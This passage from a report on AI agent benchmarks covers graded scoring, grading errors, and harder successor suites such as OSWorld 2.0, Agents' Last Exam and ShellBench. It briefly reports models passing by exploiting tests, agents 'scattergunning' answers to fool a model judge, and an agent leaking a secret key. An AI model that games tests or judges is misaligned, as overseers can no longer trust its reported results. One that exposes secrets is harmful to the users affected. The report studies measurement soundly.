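Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests where answers vary in quality but none is perfect. Its official score is based on contest performance and separates the top ten models into three tiers. When they instead counted a run as a pass if it reached the median human contestant's score, five models passed 39 of the 40 tasks and the top ten fell into one tier. Across all 145 models, though, 48 percent of runs beat the median human. Giving partial credit to runs below the median didn't separate the top ten either, because the lost information was about how far runs exceeded it.

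Raising the passing mark to the contest winner's score only changed which models the test could distinguish. The top ten newer models split into two tiers, but 89 percent of models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. It uses a measured quantity J, such as running time, and compares it with a baseline J_base and a strong reference J_ref:

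s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

The baseline scores 0 and the reference scores 1. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds at the baseline and 25 seconds in the reference solution. The reference is four times faster than the baseline, so an agent that gets the program down to 12.5 seconds, eight times faster, scores log 8 / log 4, or 1.5. Results that are worse than the baseline or fail a separate correctness check score 0.

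The logarithm makes the score independent of the unit of measurement and gives equal credit for equal proportional improvements, so halving the time from 100 to 50 seconds earns as much as halving it from 50 to 25. It also limits the influence of a few extreme results. On ALE-Bench, the top 5 percent of tasks contributed 79 percent of the total for a score based on simple differences, compared with 11 percent for the logarithmic score. A cap of 3 per task limits this influence further.

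The graded score restored ALE-Bench's three tiers, but because the benchmark has only 40 tasks, Dong and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two. The method helps less when pass/fail scoring still separates agents. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scoring separated the top ten into four tiers, while the graded score separated them into three.

### Does graded credit measure reliability?

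To try the idea on an ordinary agent benchmark, Dong and colleagues reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks whose tests already measured a quantity and then discarded it. Four models attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail results but differed greatly in quality. On a task to speed up financial calculations, all three models passed every run, but Opus 5's median program was 10.9 times as fast as the reference point, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

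The graded score is valuable to someone choosing a model to write fast code, but it doesn't measure how often each model fails. Suppose agent A passes 99 of 100 tasks with an average graded score of 1.5 on those it passes, and agent B passes all 100 with an average of 1.2. Agent A has the higher overall score, about 1.49, although it is the only one that failed a task. Dong and colleagues keep such failures visible by reporting the pass rate first and the graded score second. But the pass rate has the same margin of error as before, so the graded score can distinguish between agents without showing which one is more reliable.

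Measured quantities could still give some warning of failures. If a task has a ten-second limit, an agent whose programs take eight to nine seconds is closer to failing than one whose programs always take two. Measurements can also expose cheating. Two runs by a fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed by exploiting the test, and both stood out in the measurements.

However, few tasks have a quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found one in 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. They found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, although samples this small can't rule out that 10 to 15 percent of a benchmark's tasks have one. When an agent has to exchange a keyboard or delete a browser's cookies, the final state is either right or wrong, and one correct result can't be better than another.

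Benchmark builders could rewrite some tasks to measure a quantity, as SWE-fficiency does by asking agents to make existing software faster. But this tests a different skill, so a company couldn't learn from it how often an agent fails to fix a bug.

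## Do cleaner or harder successor benchmarks solve the problem?

Developers have five main ways to improve or replace a benchmark that has flawed tasks or tied scores at the top. Each one fixes some faults and leaves others:

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repair old tasks | False fails, and false passes if someone checks the passes | Contamination, tied scores, small samples |
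| Write harder tasks | Tied scores | Flawed tasks, small samples, no measure of routine work |
| Keep tasks private | Contamination | Flaws, which outsiders can no longer find |
| Replace tasks regularly | Contamination, outdated tasks | New flaws in each release, weaker comparisons over time |
| Run ordinary tasks many times | Chance variation between runs | Grading errors, small numbers of tasks |

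### Repairing old tasks

τ³-bench, which Sierra released in March 2026, combines repairs with harder new tasks. In the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, Sierra corrected wrong answer keys, removed ambiguities and tightened the grading. Many of the corrections came from outsiders, including an audit at Amazon and contributions from Anthropic.

Repairs can make tasks passable, as Terminal-Bench's did for several that no agent had passed before. But even a careful team can miss many flaws. XLANG Lab, which built OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the first release. That is over an hour for each of the 369 tasks, and the median task takes a person about two minutes. The lab later collected about 300 reported issues.

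Continual repairs also make scores from different dates hard to compare, as Epoch AI warns about OSWorld. And they don't restore room for scores to rise. By August 2026, the best score on the repaired version was 90.2 percent, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

Fixing one kind of grading error can make another more common. Mercor (2026) changed the model judge for APEX-Agents, a suite of banking, consulting and legal tasks, because the old judge gave credit for "scattergunning", where an agent offers many answers in the hope that one is right. Mercor's staff labeled 1,407 rubric items by hand to tune the new judge. It caught far more scattergunning, but it wrongly rejected 8.0 percent of correct items, up from 5.3 percent. Mercor considers the tradeoff worthwhile, but the new judge would be less accurate than the old one for an agent that rarely scattergunned and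 was nearly always right.

### Harder tasks restore room at the top

The new banking tasks in τ³-bench require an agent to search 698 internal documents for the right policy and then carry it out. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed about 25 percent of them. When Sierra gave models the exact documents they needed, the pass rate rose only to 40 percent.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the instructions, matching receipts to bank charges, reacting to an email that arrives while it is working, and asking the user about an inconsistency. The grader checks an average of 27 details of the result in each task. A task counts as complete only if every check passes, but a separate score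 gives partial credit for the checks that pass.

When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8 percent. Claude Opus 5 leads a later leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, with 44.3 percent of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.7 percent.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), also from June, covers professional work in 55 fields, such as laying out a circuit board or pricing stock options. Its 1,490 task instances come from projects that more than 250 experts had already completed. At launch, the best agent fully passed 24.0 percent of the public tasks. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* at 45.9 percent.

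That headroom may not last long, as the rapid rise in SWE-bench Pro scores showed. While it lasts, grading errors are hard to notice among the many real failures. If a grader wrongly rejected 10 percent of correct work, those mistakes would make up only about 3 percent of the recorded failures of an agent that scores 20.6 percent.

### Why longer tasks are harder to grade

Small grading errors add up when a task must pass many checks. If each of 27 checks independently failed correct work 1 percent of the time, a perfect agent would pass only 76 percent of tasks. To keep false fails below 0.1 percent of tasks, each check could wrongly fail correct work only about once in 27,000 times.

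XLANG Lab and collaborators guard against this in three stages. First, a coding agent writes tests for the grader. Next, two people independently complete the whole task to check that the instruction is sufficient and that the grader covers the intended result. Finally, several leading agents attempt the task, and their runs reveal solutions nobody had anticipated.

The team looks for both false passes and false fails. For example, a task might ask for the shortest walking route while the grader checks only the stops along the way, so a driving route would pass. To prevent false fails, the team loosens checks that fail answers over harmless formatting differences, or makes the instruction more precise. Model judges decide only about 12 percent of the total score. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* notes that every judge added to a benchmark is another measuring instrument to validate.

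Having two people complete each of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, at about 1.6 hours per task, would take roughly 350 hours. Before the first OSWorld release, the team spent about 32 hours checking for every hour of task work and still missed about 300 issues. Checking OSWorld 2.0 at the same rate would take about 5,600 hours.

Revisions have already made OSWorld 2.0 scores hard to compare. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading. OpenAI publishes scores on a subset of tasks that runs offline, and Anthropic modified some tasks and grading for one of its models. Steel.dev reports a run by Snorkel AI in which Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4 percent of the tasks, while Snorkel AI's own leaderboard lists the same model at 44.3 percent.

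Agents' Last Exam has also changed. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2 percent of 147 public tasks on an archived leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and 43.4 percent of 122 tasks on version 1.1. That is about 56 passes on the old set and 53 on the new one, so the model failed about 22 fewer tasks on the new set. The developers may have removed broken tasks, hard ones or both. GPT-5.6 Sol's score barely changed, from 30.6 percent on a 152-task version in July, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), to 30.3 percent on version 1.1, though the effort settings differed.

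One way to keep difficult tasks gradable is to choose work with a checkable result. Sun and colleagues reject a task such as designing a role-playing game with monsters, because it has no objective target. They would accept reproducing an existing game, since a script can compare the maps and characters. They avoid model judges wherever a script can grade the work, and experts review whether each grader's limits are too narrow or too loose. These rules should reduce false verdicts, but they exclude much of the open-ended work that professionals do.

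### Raising the standard for a pass

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tries to prevent false passes by testing whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's change, not only whether the code works (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grader combines hidden tests with a rubric written by maintainers. The rubric covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it follows the project's style and conventions.

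Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison.

This addresses the gap METR found between passing SWE-bench's tests and satisfying maintainers. But merging is partly a matter of taste, and the maintainers in that study also rejected many human patches that their projects had already merged. A written rubric should reduce such disagreements, but a FrontierCode score can't show how far an agent is from perfect unless someone also grades good human work by the same rubric.

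The main set in version 1.1 consists of the 100 hardest tasks. Choosing tasks by difficulty can also raise the share of flawed ones, as happens when builders keep tasks that no agent passes.

### Private tasks and regular replacement

The original Agents' Last Exam had 1,490 instances. Sun and colleagues made 150 public and kept 1,017 private, while the other 323 still awaited final checks. About every six months, they make some private tasks public and retire old public ones. The official ranking is based on held-out private tasks, which a model can't have memorized if its developers have never seen them.

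But outsiders found many of the flaws in τ-bench and OSWorld, and they can't inspect private tasks. Rotation partly solves this if the organizers choose at random which tasks to publish, because outsiders can then audit those tasks and estimate how many of the remaining private ones are flawed.

Other suites replace tasks mainly to keep up with how people use agents. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) argues that a fixed benchmark can remain reproducible while becoming less relevant to the work users care about. Its developers build each dated release from public signals of demand, selecting tasks from a larger pool that held 157 runnable candidates for the first release.

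When METR (2026) updated the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, it added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, so 126 of the 228 tasks in the new suite were new or changed. An error rate measured on the old suite would therefore be a poor estimate of the new suite's error rate.

A regularly updated suite may also be small. Snorkel AI reports that Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks. An agent that passed all of them could still fail up to about 4.5 percent of similar tasks.

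### Everyday tasks, run many times

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) comes closest to testing routine work. It draws on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants, grouped by topic. Developers built 100 tasks from the most common groups, such as replying to an email or planning a trip. In 90 of them, the agent's work must satisfy every item on a rubric, and scripts grade the other ten. Two people checked each task's environment, and two senior reviewers had to approve the finished task.

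The first version of the study reported 53,100 attempts by 12 models. The December version has 84,600 attempts by 19 models, nearly all of them tested in five harnesses. Each combination of model and harness attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5 percent of its attempts but passed all three attempts in only 48.8 percent of cases.

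The failure rate of more than a third applies to this benchmark's tasks and may not hold for everyday requests. The developers filled the agents' workspaces with outdated and conflicting records, and an automated review considered each task's difficulty before people approved it. The score also weights every task equally, no matter how common the request is.

One task shows how much the result depends on the rubric. The agent has to choose a restaurant for four friends based on allergies, travel time and budget, and write a short note explaining the choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed only because the note didn't name all the required sources.

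The request is for "the exact files you used" to decide on budget and timing. The rubric requires five particular records: a chat, a calendar entry, past spending, the booking confirmation and a list of vouchers. An agent that relied on three of these and named those three in its note has arguably done what the request says, though a user might want all five. Counting such notes as successes would raise the pass rate on this task from 26 to 87 percent. Rubric items about sources appear in 77 of the 100 tasks.

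The judge adds more uncertainty. It was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also a contestant and came third. Koc and colleagues had people recheck 278 of its decisions on single rubric items. The reviewers disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. On safety items, such as not revealing private information, they disagreed with 7 of 17 fails. If 6 percent of item-level passes were wrong at random, a run that passed eight items would have about a 39 percent chance of containing a false pass. The true figure is probably lower, because false passes should be rarer when the work is good, but nobody checked the verdicts on whole tasks.

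ShellBench has only 100 tasks, so an agent that passed all of them on every attempt could still fail up to 3 percent of similar tasks, no matter how many attempts it made.

### The case for harder suites

Harder suites can show progress that older ones miss. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified but completed 20.6 percent of OSWorld 2.0. Later models can therefore gain at most 16.5 points over it on the older suite, but nearly 80 on the newer one.

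Some failures also appear only in long tasks, so a suite of two-minute tasks would reveal few of these problems. XLANG Lab and collaborators found that agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Less than 7 percent of the agents' activity involved recovering from mistakes and repairing them. One agent uploaded a project's code as asked but included a secret key. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none that take more than 163 minutes.

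Long tasks could even help measure very low failure rates. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent, and neither can recover from a mistake:

| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (original OSWorld) | 74% | 97% |
| 318 (OSWorld 2.0, average for Opus 4.7) | 4% | 73% |

A small number of long tasks would clearly separate these agents. But agents can correct some mistakes, and one error often leads to another. XLANG Lab and collaborators found that most failures came from losing track of the whole task rather than from slips in basic operations. So an agent's completion rate on long tasks doesn't measure how often it would fail a two-minute job.

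Agents' Last Exam is even further from routine work. Sun and colleagues attribute about three quarters of one agent's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, mostly because it lacked specialist knowledge. An agent that can't run a brain-imaging analysis may still process refunds reliably. Two agents could both score 45 percent on the exam while one fails 1 in 50 refunds and the other 1 in 1,000.

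τ³-bench includes a compromise that keeps routine jobs but makes the conditions harder. Its voice tests ask agents to look up orders or book flights while the caller interrupts, speaks over background noise or has a bad connection. Text agents that reason before answering pass about 85 percent of tasks, while voice agents in realistic conditions pass 26 to 38 percent. Because the jobs themselves are familiar, developers don't need to invent difficult new ones. The failures are also ones that real callers would meet, such as an agent mishearing one letter of a confirmation code.

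### What a last-mile benchmark would need

A suite for measuring last-mile reliability would have to combine features that are now spread across several benchmarks:

| Feature | Which suites have it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, sampled in proportion to how often people need it | ShellBench and TerminalWorld in part |
| About 3,000 independent tasks, enough to test a claim of 99.9 percent | None of these |
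| People who complete each task before release | OSWorld 2.0 |
| Checks for both false passes and false fails | OSWorld 2.0; ShellBench for single rubric items |
| Wrong verdicts much rarer than the failures it measures | None has shown this |
| Several runs of every task | ShellBench, τ-bench |
| Private tasks that later become public | Agents' Last Exam |
| Numbered or dated releases | Terminal-Bench, OSWorld 2.0, Claw-Eval-Live |

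TerminalWorld, the largest of these suites, has 1,530 tasks reconstructed from recordings of people's command-line work, according to *Terminal and software agent benchmark comparison*. Its developers checked the tests against complete, empty and partial solutions, which can reveal some tests that reject correct work or accept incorrect work. If all the tasks were independent and correctly graded, a perfect score would put an upper bound of about 0.2 percent on the failure rate.

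Agents' Last Exam has almost as many instances, but they come from only 960 workflows. One workflow, for example, includes 18 workpieces that share the same grading code. A mistake in that code could affect all 18, so they provide less evidence than 18 separate tasks would.

Human review is the hardest feature to scale. Koc and colleagues compared ShellBench with 26 other benchmarks and found only seven whose developers reported that at least two people had checked every task. Running the agents would cost much less on short tasks. One attempt at each of 3,000 tasks like those in ShellBench would cost about $3,300 with GPT-6 Astra, while 3,000 tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0 would cost about $217,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.
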